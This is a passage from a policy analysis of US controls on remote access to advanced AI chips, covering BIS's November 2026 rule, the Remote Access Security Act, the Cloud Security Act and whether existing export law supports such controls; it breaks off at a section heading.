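The 2023 control had been in doubt for about a year. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS had moved it to a different part of the EAR under the AI Diffusion Rule, and after BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the control had survived. BIS did not settle the matter until May 31, 2026, less than six months before it extended the control. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS's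 guidance that day confirmed that the requirement, in place since November 17, 2023, still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

BIS had also used chip licenses to restrict remote use before. The license exception in the 2009 letter barred nationals of certain countries from using exported computers "computationally". More recently, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, made it easier to get a license to sell certain AI chips to buyers in China and Macau, but required exporters to confirm that no banned user would get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. Buyers had to vet their own customers, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this requirement covered cloud providers renting out the chips' computing power. BIS was therefore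 already considering a chip's future remote users when deciding whether to allow its sale.

If this reasoning is right, BIS did not need the Remote Access Security Act to restrict the large rentals that most worry the bill's sponsors. BIS has made that case mainly by issuing the rule, which restricts only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the three kinds of transaction ECRA already covers. BIS could also leave its 2009 and 2014 letters in place, because the rule controls the delivery of a chip rather than logging in to it.

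Acting under existing law was also faster. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, while no version of a remote-access bill had become law more than two years after the House first passed one. H.R. 2683 would still have left BIS to write regulations much like these.

A later administration could rescind the rule, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A more serious weakness is that BIS's leverage comes mostly from chips a data center has yet to receive. A firm that has filled its building and plans no further purchases has less to lose.

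### The official rationale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues in the rule's preamble that access to this much computing lets companies train and run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. Its examples are the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Most of this resembles its reasons for the 2022 and 2023 chip controls. The mention of running models matters because a company can need thousands of chips to serve a finished model to its users.

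The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, the change follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip that BIS previously called an advanced AI chip, such as the H100 from 2022. The new term does not limit the rule to machines more intelligent than people.

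The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its November 15 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual because BIS normally writes its own regulations, although it consults other departments. BIS will still have to interpret the rule, decide license applications and investigate violations.

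The statement came during a public dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed International, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore-based Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier in November.

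Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Megaspeed case combines two problems that BIS addresses separately in the rule: diverting chips to China without a license, which was already illegal, and renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies, which generally was not.

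### How section 744.24 applies to a new sale

The main provision is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppose that in December 2026 the Malaysian firm orders another thousand H100s, which it plans to rent to the Shanghai company. Whether the seller needs a license under this section depends on the chips, what the seller knows, how much computing the data center will provide and who will get it.

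The section covers chips classified under 3A090 and computers and components under 4A090, along with the related ".z" products and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it excludes high-bandwidth memory (paragraph 3A090.c), the fast memory that chipmakers place next to an AI processor. The H100s are covered whether the seller ships them as separate parts or inside servers.

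**The seller's knowledge.** A license is required only if the exporter, reexporter or transferor knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips are going to a data center that will provide the restricted service. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. A seller that knows the Malaysian firm's main client is in Shanghai cannot protect itself by leaving the client's name out of the contract.

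The data center must provide more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP to the restricted customers, or about 760 H100s. The thousand H100s exceed this threshold, at about 15.8 million. Only the computing provided to these customers counts, so a data center with 50,000 H100s that rents a hundred of them to a Chinese company is well below the limit. Because TPP measures how fast chips can work rather than how much work they have done, the threshold appears to limit how much hardware a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can rent it.

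BIS counts "linked data centers" together to prevent an operator from staying below the limit by, for example, putting 700 H100s in each of three neighboring buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites check whether BIS would add them together, and consider keeping computing for D:5 customers separate. Large cloud companies have the most work to do, because they normally connect their data centers so that work can move between them.

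**The customer.** The computing must go "to or for" a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country. This includes indirect access. If a reseller in Singapore rented the thousand H100s and let the Shanghai company use them, the data center would still be providing computing for a Chinese company. The Shanghai company's subsidiary in Dubai would also count, because of its parent.

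The location of the data center does not matter for this test. The rule mainly targets data centers that serve companies from countries under US arms embargoes but are located elsewhere. Some early reports suggested that location did matter. Johnson (2026), for example, wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the restrictions applied to data centers in the embargoed countries. Johnson counted more than 20 countries on the embargo list, including Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, but China has by far the largest AI industry of any of them.

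The seller in the example therefore needs a license, and BIS will review the application case by case. That is milder than the presumption of denial that the 2023 revision set for selling such chips to Chinese companies, although BIS had already moved certain chips to case-by-case review in January 2026. On paper, the Shanghai company could find it easier to get approval to rent the most powerful chips than to buy them, which fits poorly with BIS's stated aim of aligning the controls on remote access with those on shipment. But BIS has discretion and could still refuse nearly every application.

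### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products, posts or videos to show each user. BIS mentions online retailers and social media companies as typical users and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to Chinese shopping and video companies with customers abroad, which may need many chips near those customers.

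The exception is the only part of the test that depends on what the customer does with the chips. The same H100s can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, so a customer could describe its plans truthfully when it signed the contract and change them later. A data center that relies on the exception therefore needs a way to know what its customer is running, but the provider in the 2009 letter said it could not see this.

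### Later changes of use and foreign-made equipment

BIS also wanted to cover data centers that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. Suppose the Malaysian firm buys a thousand H100s to serve a bank in Kuala Lumpur, and the bank's contract ends a year later. If the firm then rents the chips to the Shanghai company, it needs a license under the rule because it is changing the chips' end use within Malaysia. This is true even though no chip moves and the original seller has no part in the deal. BIS requires the data center's owner or operator, or any other party that makes the transfer, to get the license.

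This applies even to a company that took no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster. A firm that bought the H100s secondhand would therefore have the same duty as the first owner. This provision comes closest to regulating the rental itself, and it depends heavily on how "in-country transfer" is defined.

Section 744.24 also removes a common way for foreign-made equipment to fall outside the EAR. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is normally exempt if controlled US parts make up no more than a small share of its value, usually 25 percent. A company abroad could, for example, build a few American chips into a much larger computing system and resell it without US permission. Companies may not rely on this rule if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the restricted use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the controls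 follow the US chip into any product that contains it.

### Deadlines, including for services already running

The rule has several dates:

- **November 19, 2026:** BIS published the rule in the Federal Register and it took effect. Some shipments already on their way got a further 30 days, on certain conditions.
- **January 19, 2027:** Public comments are due.
- **February 17, 2027:** The 90-day period for existing services ends.

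An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson reported that BIS cited its authority under ECRA to skip the usual prior notice and comment. BIS had issued its main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 the same way. It may revise the rule after reading the comments, but companies must comply in the meantime.

The 90-day period applies to data centers that were already providing more than the threshold amount to restricted customers before publication. To continue, they must obtain a license by the deadline "or face future export restrictions". An operator that files in January could still be waiting for BIS's decision at the deadline, and would then have to choose between cutting off its customer and risking those restrictions.

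The wording of that penalty shows the limits of regulating remote use through controls on the chip. BIS threatens the operator's future supply, presumably because it can no longer withhold chips that are already running. This threat is severe for a growing data center company, which will want newer chips within a few years. It would matter much less to an operator that expects to earn back its investment from one long Chinese contract and then close.

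In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told bona fide operators of data centers already using advanced chips that they did not have to stop, as long as they otherwise followed the EAR. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* described this as a reprieve that lasted only "until further notice". In the November rule, BIS addressed whether earlier rentals had been lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls its claims on that point "contestable". An operator applying for a license therefore has to consider how its application describes its past business as well as its plans.

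### The license requirement for five countries

Separately, the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips delivered there may end up somewhere else without permission. Because this requirement depends on the destination, the Malaysian firm needs a license for its H100s even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals and it has never done business with a Chinese company.

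This is a large change for Southeast Asian data centers. Under the 2023 rules, the destination-based license requirement covered country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam and much of the Middle East. The November rule restores that requirement and adds the five new countries. Malaysia was in none of these groups, so a Malaysian-owned company could usually buy H100s without a license. That made Malaysia a convenient place to build data centers for Chinese customers.

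The requirement does not apply when the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. To use this exclusion, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report the transaction to BIS. An American cloud company can keep supplying its data center near Kuala Lumpur without a license for each delivery, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. BIS presumably finds American companies easier to supervise, but the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage.

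The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. If the American company's data center in Malaysia provided more than the threshold amount of computing to Chinese customers, the company would still need a license under section 744.24.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, emphasized how much discretion the rule gives Secretary Lutnick over which buyers need more safeguards. For example, if data centers for Chinese customers moved from Malaysia to the Philippines, he could extend the requirement there. Until he did, section 744.24 would still apply to the largest rentals, but BIS would have to rely on sellers and operators to recognize them.

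BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion. It said it would consider restricting imports from their countries, adding license requirements for chips and lowering the countries' status in the US export-control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods, or temporarily prohibit exports to them. Malaysia or Thailand could therefore lose trade because of a private data center's actions, which gives their governments a reason to supervise the industry themselves.

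### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Other provisions of the rule concern how Chinese companies might get advanced chips made abroad. Many chip designers have no factory, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. An earlier BIS rule requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are data center chips classified under 3A090.a. A foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that the chip is something else, such as a phone processor.

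The November rule narrows the ways of doing this for designers that BIS has not approved or authorized. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The change affects chip factories and the companies that package and test the chips. BIS says the change will give the government oversight of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced factories in third countries. Without such controls, a Chinese company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could design its own and look for a foreign factory to make them.

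BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers with different license requirements. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), it was also meant to limit China's access to computing in offshore data centers. The Trump administration adopted this aim from its predecessor, but restricted particular customers and five countries instead of assigning every country to a tier.

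BIS kept some parts of the Diffusion Rule. The most relevant is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product test for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster treats as a major feature of the new system. This test brings chips made in Taiwan under the EAR, and Section 744.24 would cover far fewer chips without it.

### First reactions

Some of the bill's strongest supporters welcomed the rule. Moolenaar called it "an important step" in a statement his committee published as *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The headline suggests that BIS had solved the problem, but his wording allows that more may be needed. He did not say that the rule had made the Remote Access Security Act unnecessary. Supporters of the bill can consistently welcome the rule, because it shows what BIS would do with a broader power.

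President Trump was more guarded. On the day BIS filed the rule, he left for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year. The Associated Press reported that he acknowledged the tension between Treasury and Commerce, said he understood both sides, and suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This shows the risk of relying on case-by-case review, since the administration could approve more or fewer licenses depending on whether it wanted better relations with China.

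US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Xi might retaliate before his meeting with Trump, and a CNBC report that Nvidia was warning its customers against renting chips to China. If CNBC was right, Nvidia was already passing the restriction on to data centers, as BIS intended. The article also cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies were using distillation more, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs, so it could soften the effect of losing rented chips.

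Malaysia and Singapore made statements about Megaspeed the week before the rule came out. Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country welcomed investment in data centers but would not let itself be used to get around export controls. Malaysia was investigating whether companies had sent chips on to other countries. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Both statements concerned the movement of chips across borders, and neither committed its government to stopping local data centers from renting chips to Chinese companies, which section 744.24 restricts.

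Morrison Foerster advised data center operators, cloud providers, chip designers and factories to review their contracts and customer checks. The firm singled out the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as subjects for public comment. A small change to either could decide whether a data center needs a license.

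## The case against licensing remote access and the lighter alternatives

No one argued against H.R. 2683 on the House floor before the vote, including the 22 members who voted against it. House rules reserve half the debate time for opponents, but Amo controlled that half and supported the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) put the debate at almost 14 minutes and noted that all 22 votes against the bill came from Republicans.

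The public case against licensing comes from trade groups and policy analysts. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress on behalf of 80 companies that make chips, run clouds and build AI models, warning that the Remote Access Security Act could harm the competitiveness of American companies. Tan (2026) raises a broader set of objections in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Neither rejects every control on rented computing. ITI asked Congress to narrow the bill "at a minimum", and Tan expects the United States to need some restriction eventually if it keeps trying to hold back China's AI.

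### A power over ordinary software

H.R. 2683 would let BIS control remote use of any item under US jurisdiction. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that text covers hosted software. Suppose an engineer in Brazil uses an American design program that runs on a server in Germany. BIS told software companies in 2014 that this kind of use involves no export of software. Under the bill, if the Secretary of Commerce found that use of the program "could pose a serious risk", BIS could require a license before the engineer logged in.

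Even if BIS never required licenses for remote access, companies might spend money preparing for them. Many have never had to treat a login as a transaction that needs an export check. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that they would need more due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions. It expected the effects to extend beyond data centers to technology platforms that offer remote computing. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the industry also foresaw privacy concerns, since companies would have to check and monitor their users more closely.

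Supporters reply that the bill creates no new export restrictions and only extends BIS's existing authority to remote access, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). That is correct, since nobody would need a license until BIS acted.

A coalition letter from other supporters, Foundation for American Innovation's *The Remote Access Security Act and ENFORCE Act*, went further, calling the authority "narrow and targeted" and describing it as a power over AI chips already under export controls. The text the House passed mentions neither AI chips nor China, so BIS would decide whether to narrow the authority, and a later administration could decide differently.

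A recent dispute over AI models suggests that this worry is plausible. According to IAPS, the Secretary of Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export, reexport or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence users and uses. It applied to sending or taking a model out of the United States. IAPS finds it unclear whether that includes a foreign customer who only sends the model questions, but Anthropic shut off access anyway.

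Opponents of a broad bill can cite this as a sign of how readily an administration might restrict an ordinary online service. IAPS warns that too broad a bill "risks handing the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services", but the lesson it draws is that Congress could use the bill to say clearly what BIS may do about access to AI models. BIS would then have less reason to rely on powers poorly suited to the problem. H.R. 2683 would give BIS the power without setting those limits.

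The breadth objection is therefore a good argument for rewriting the House bill but a much weaker one against S. 3519, the Senate's narrower version. ITI acknowledged "some improvements" in an earlier version McCormick and Wyden had offered as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill. It still wanted more precision, and named computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity as the areas where the rules should apply.

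### Chips that a provider can switch off

Some analysts see renting AI chips to Chinese companies as a source of American leverage, because the provider can end access in minutes. A Chinese company that buys a thousand H100s can keep using them however badly relations with Washington deteriorate.

Tan describes cloud restrictions as a tool that Washington could use quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once. In the meantime, Chinese companies that can rent Nvidia chips have less reason to switch to domestic ones. If Washington cut them off early, it would give up that leverage for a small immediate gain, and Beijing might respond by speeding up its effort to make all its own chips.

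This argument works better for running AI models than for training them. A company that answers millions of users' questions on rented chips needs those chips every day, so losing them would disrupt its service immediately. But when the Shanghai company in the earlier example finishes its training run, it downloads the model and keeps it even if the Malaysian provider cuts off access to the chips. BIS justifies the chip controls largely by what trained models could do, and a threat to cut off access does little about models that Chinese companies have already trained.

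Leverage also depends on who can cut off access. In Kuala Lumpur, that is a Malaysian firm with a strong commercial reason to keep its customer. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity under contracts of five to seven years. An operator would not give up that income just because an American official asked. Washington needs a legal means of forcing the operator to end access, and H.R. 2683 would provide one.

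Tan acknowledges this in making the case for controls, arguing that the authority alone could help the United States win concessions, even if BIS never used it. The leverage argument supports passing the bill and then waiting to use the authority. It is a stronger objection to the November 2026 rule, which carries out part of the threat, although BIS can still adjust the pressure through individual licensing decisions.

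Opponents also argue that rentals help American intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability. A Chinese developer that trains its models in an American cloud may therefore reveal something about its progress.

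Tan does not settle how valuable this information is. Tan also notes that Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, American agencies learn the least from overseas rentals, which are the ones that most concern Congress.

China could also retaliate against restrictions on rented chips, whether they came from Congress or from BIS, by limiting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. It imposed sweeping restrictions on those exports in 2025 after the United States extended some export controls to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, though American tariffs also contributed to that decision. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and the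 American defense industry depends on them.

### Whether customers would move to Chinese suppliers

ITI's main commercial argument is that American restrictions help Chinese competitors. Nvidia has long made a similar argument, that broad access to its chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. According to Gear Live, Charles Mok warned in a July 2026 article in *The Diplomat* that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in other countries toward Chinese technology. Gear Live itself argues that customers whom American providers turn away will train their models on Huawei Cloud or Alibaba Cloud instead.

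If the Shanghai company loses its rented H100s, it will probably use more Chinese chips. The bill's sponsors expect this, and they aim to leave the company with fewer or worse chips than it could rent. The substitution argument is more troubling for customers no one in Washington wants to restrict, such as a bank in Jakarta or a university in São Paulo. They might leave an American supplier because its identity checks were slow, or because they feared that a future rule would cut them off too.

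They can leave only if someone else has chips to offer. In September 2025 ITI cited reports that China planned to triple its output of AI chips, and quoted an executive at a Chinese chipmaker who said domestic output "won't be an issue for long" because so much capacity would open the next year. Eight months later, Tan still described a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips available for export. Both accounts can be right, because Chinese factories may be making many more chips while Chinese companies buy nearly all of them. Beijing has encouraged these purchases by requiring its technology companies to use more domestic chips.

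Moving to Alibaba Cloud is not an easy way around the shortage either. Under the 2023 headquarters test, Alibaba needs a license to buy Nvidia's advanced chips for its data centers abroad. Tan reports that Alibaba has relied on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train its own models. If new controls stopped Alibaba from renting those chips, it would also have fewer advanced chips available for other customers.

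The shortage makes large-scale substitution unlikely for now, but data centers last much longer than a shortage. An operator planning a building in 2026 has to guess which suppliers will be reliable in 2030. Tan's figures show how much business is at stake:

- The Southeast Asian data center market may exceed $30 billion by 2030.
- American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.
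- The region's co-location business, in which companies rent space, power and cooling for their own servers, may grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

These figures describe the whole market, only part of which depends on Chinese customers, so they are not estimates of what licensing would cost. ITI told Congress that the AI industry would invest $2.9 trillion over three years, but it gave no figure for the sales its members would lose if the Remote Access Security Act became law.

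In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Tan. That is $80,000 per chip over the life of the deal. A provider that lost such a customer would need another willing to pay a similar price. If demand for AI computing stayed high, it might find one quickly, and Nvidia would have sold the chips either way. The provider would lose much more if it had built a data center specifically for Chinese customers and could not fill it.

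Supporters of controls argue that remote access can also reduce American sales, because Chinese developers that train competitive models on rented American chips may take customers from American AI companies. A cloud provider that earns $1.2 billion from a Chinese developer does not bear that loss. Neither side has offered an estimate comparing the two effects on sales, so the commercial argument remains mostly a disagreement about how soon China will have enough good chips to export.

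### Costs for allies and foreign data centers

Much of the burden of an American rule on rented chips would fall outside the United States. The Malaysian firm would have to ask who its customers are and who owns them, wait for BIS to decide on a license, and perhaps give up its largest contract. Tan expects governments to object to the lost revenue and to American officials setting conditions on data centers on their soil. Customers elsewhere may also be reluctant to share their data. When the idea of extending chip controls to the cloud was new, The Diplomat (2024) argued that European firms, for instance, had little incentive to do so.

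The AI Diffusion Rule raised the same concern a year before the House vote on H.R. 2683. It would have put most countries in a middle tier with limits on how many advanced chips they could buy. Harithas (2025) wrote that analysts expected these countries either to seek a place in the top tier or to drift toward China, and suggested that some might instead form their own bloc. The government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so these predictions were never tested.

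The November 2026 rule's license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts American cloud companies, which weakens the claim that controls mainly hurt American business. The requirement may help those companies at the expense of local cloud providers, which is likely to make the local governments more resentful.

The early evidence from the five countries is thin. Malaysia and Singapore sounded cooperative in their statements about Megaspeed, but both were responding to suspected smuggling. They may be less cooperative about a rule that restricts lawful local business.

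The rule also affects companies that don't rent out chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports the rule's effect on chip factories, and its headline warns of harm to Korean manufacturers. Previously, a small chip designer could avoid the presumption that its product was a restricted AI chip if a US-approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung. The rule removes this option for designers in the five countries and in China, Russia and other countries of concern. These designers must now become approved or authorized themselves.

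BIS wants to stop Chinese owners from ordering AI chips through a shell company in Singapore. But a genuine Singaporean chip designer also loses the option to order them, and Samsung may lose the business. These losses come from the rule's provisions on chip manufacturing, so a law that covered only renting would not cause them. They do show how a measure aimed at China can take business from an ally's companies.

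Trust in American suppliers also depends on how the government makes its rules. BIS had credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing one of its rules. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster adds that the industry had not anticipated some of the changes. A foreign company that spends years planning a data center has reason to worry about such surprises.

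The best reply is that a narrow rule avoids most of these drawbacks. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, requiring checks only when a customer rents more than a set amount of computing power, and reviewing only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. BIS adopted a size threshold in section 744.24 but did not limit the rule to listed companies.

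BIS could reduce the costs further by restricting only customers with known military ties. But a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese military, which found that close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A rule limited to known military suppliers would miss many companies that start selling to the military later. The finding could also count against a broader rule, because if almost any Chinese company could become a supplier, the rule would have to restrict thousands of companies that never will.

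### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

A government unsure how much harm remote chip rentals do can ask for information before it requires licenses. Two proposals take this approach, and both deal mainly with American cloud companies.

The older alternative began in January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in response to foreign hackers' use of rented American servers. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate many transactions involving foreign interests during a declared national emergency. The government did not need to show that renting a server was an export, so the order avoided the problem that BIS's 2009 letter creates for licensing under ECRA.

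President Biden added AI in an October 2023 executive order that called for reports on foreign customers' use of American clouds. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It had three main parts:

- **Identity checks.** American providers of infrastructure as a service would verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.
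- **Reports on AI training.** Providers would tell Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity.
- **Special measures.** Commerce could prohibit or limit accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in particular countries, if it found a serious problem with malicious cyber activity.

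Under this proposal, the Shanghai company could have rented H100s in Virginia without asking permission if it identified itself and Commerce had not restricted its account. The government would have learned about a large training run but could have intervened only through the special measures. In *Shut Out*, the research firm Rhodium Group described the cloud measures then in preparation as partly an effort to prevent Chinese companies from training large models on advanced chips.

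The proposal would have done much less about remote access to chips in Kuala Lumpur, because a Malaysian firm that owned its data center and sold its own service was neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American provider's service.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also commented on this lighter approach on behalf of cloud companies and firms in every industry that use cloud services. It acknowledged the aim of addressing "certain national security concerns" through customer identification. Asking for information is less burdensome than licensing, but providers still have to collect it from every foreign customer to find the few who raise such concerns.

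In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the legal basis for the proposal's reports on training. The 2021 order was unaffected, so Commerce could still have pursued the identity checks. By January 2026, however, Representative Gottheimer was drafting a bill to require Commerce to issue a similar rule, which suggests that the 2024 proposal had stalled.

### The Cloud Security Act of June 2026

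Gottheimer's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), is dated January 11, 2026, the day before the House passed H.R. 2683. It would have given Commerce 180 days to issue regulations requiring American providers to verify all their foreign customers and notify intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency about those associated with a "specified foreign entity". That term comes from the tax code, where it includes companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

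Although the draft's title refers to training AI models, Commerce would have had to cut off a customer only if it found the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company could have trained a model in an American data center as long as it did so under its own name. The draft would also have required annual reports to Congress for five years, including the percentage of cloud customers that were specified foreign entities.

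The bill that Gottheimer and Moolenaar announced on June 26 would place a much lighter burden on providers. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries to the Commerce Department. Federal law, mainly the Stored Communications Act of 1986, currently prohibits them in general from giving the government their customers' data or records. The Act has exceptions, such as when a customer consents or an emergency threatens someone's life, but a suspicious training run may not fit any of them.

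The Cloud Security Act would add an exception to that prohibition, so an American provider could tell Commerce if it suspected a customer of hiding its Chinese ownership. BIS might then investigate whether the customer had violated an existing control.

Public descriptions of the bill have been inconsistent about what it would require. Moolenaar said in the announcement that it would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the same announcement described the reports as voluntary. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reported that the bill would require customer checks, as the January draft would have. The official title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) refers only to "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", which is consistent with voluntary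 reporting.

A voluntary reporting system avoids most of the objections to licensing. It places no new duty on a software company in California or a data center in Malaysia, and foreign customers would not have to wait for a new license. But it relies on providers to report paying customers when they could stay silent. Some would report them to protect their reputation or avoid trouble with BIS later. Others would have little reason to look closely at a profitable account, and the government would not know what they had missed.

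The bill would also do little about rentals in Southeast Asia. The Malaysian firm's main reasons for not reporting its Shanghai customer are commercial, and an exception to an American privacy law would not change them. The bill could help inside the United States. Tan notes that BIS has few ways to restrict remote use of chips in American data centers, because selling a chip to an American company for domestic use is not an export. Little public information exists on whether Chinese companies rent much computing in the United States, and reports from American providers could at least show whether they do.

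Gottheimer introduced the bill as H.R. 9546 on June 30, 2026, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Like both versions of the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends.

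## Whether current law supports control of rented computing

The bill's sponsors and BIS want similar limits on large Chinese rentals, but they disagree about whether ECRA already allows them. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator McCormick as saying that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips. BIS issued the November 2026 rule without waiting for that authority.

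Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different powers as one. BIS could claim that renting out a chip is itself an export. It could restrict the delivery of a chip because of how the data center will rent it out, or restrict the help Americans give to a foreign training run. McCormick may be right that BIS cannot require a license for the rental itself, even if BIS can lawfully require one for the chip.

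### Renting as an export

ECRA's main grant of power, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items by US or foreign persons. It also covers US persons' activities relating to certain weapons programs and to foreign military, security or intelligence services, but it does not mention renting out computers.

The case for calling the Kuala Lumpur rental an export would start with ECRA's open-ended definition of "export". ECRA also requires the President to apply controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction" and lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the statute.

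Neither provision does much to support control of rented computing. The President can ignore the nature of a transaction only if it involves an export, reexport or in-country transfer. The Secretary's catch-all power exists to carry out ECRA, so it is a poor basis for controlling an activity that ECRA leaves out. If that power covered anything that threatened national security, Congress would have had little reason to list US persons' activities one by one. Congress added foreign "security" services to that list in 2022, which suggests that it thought the list had limits.

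BIS's past guidance also weakens the argument that renting out computing power is an export. BIS wrote to companies in 2009 and 2014 that remote use was not an export, and Congress did not reverse that position when it passed ECRA four years after the second letter. The sponsors are therefore probably right that BIS would need new legislation to require a license for remote use.

### Restricting the chip because of who will use it

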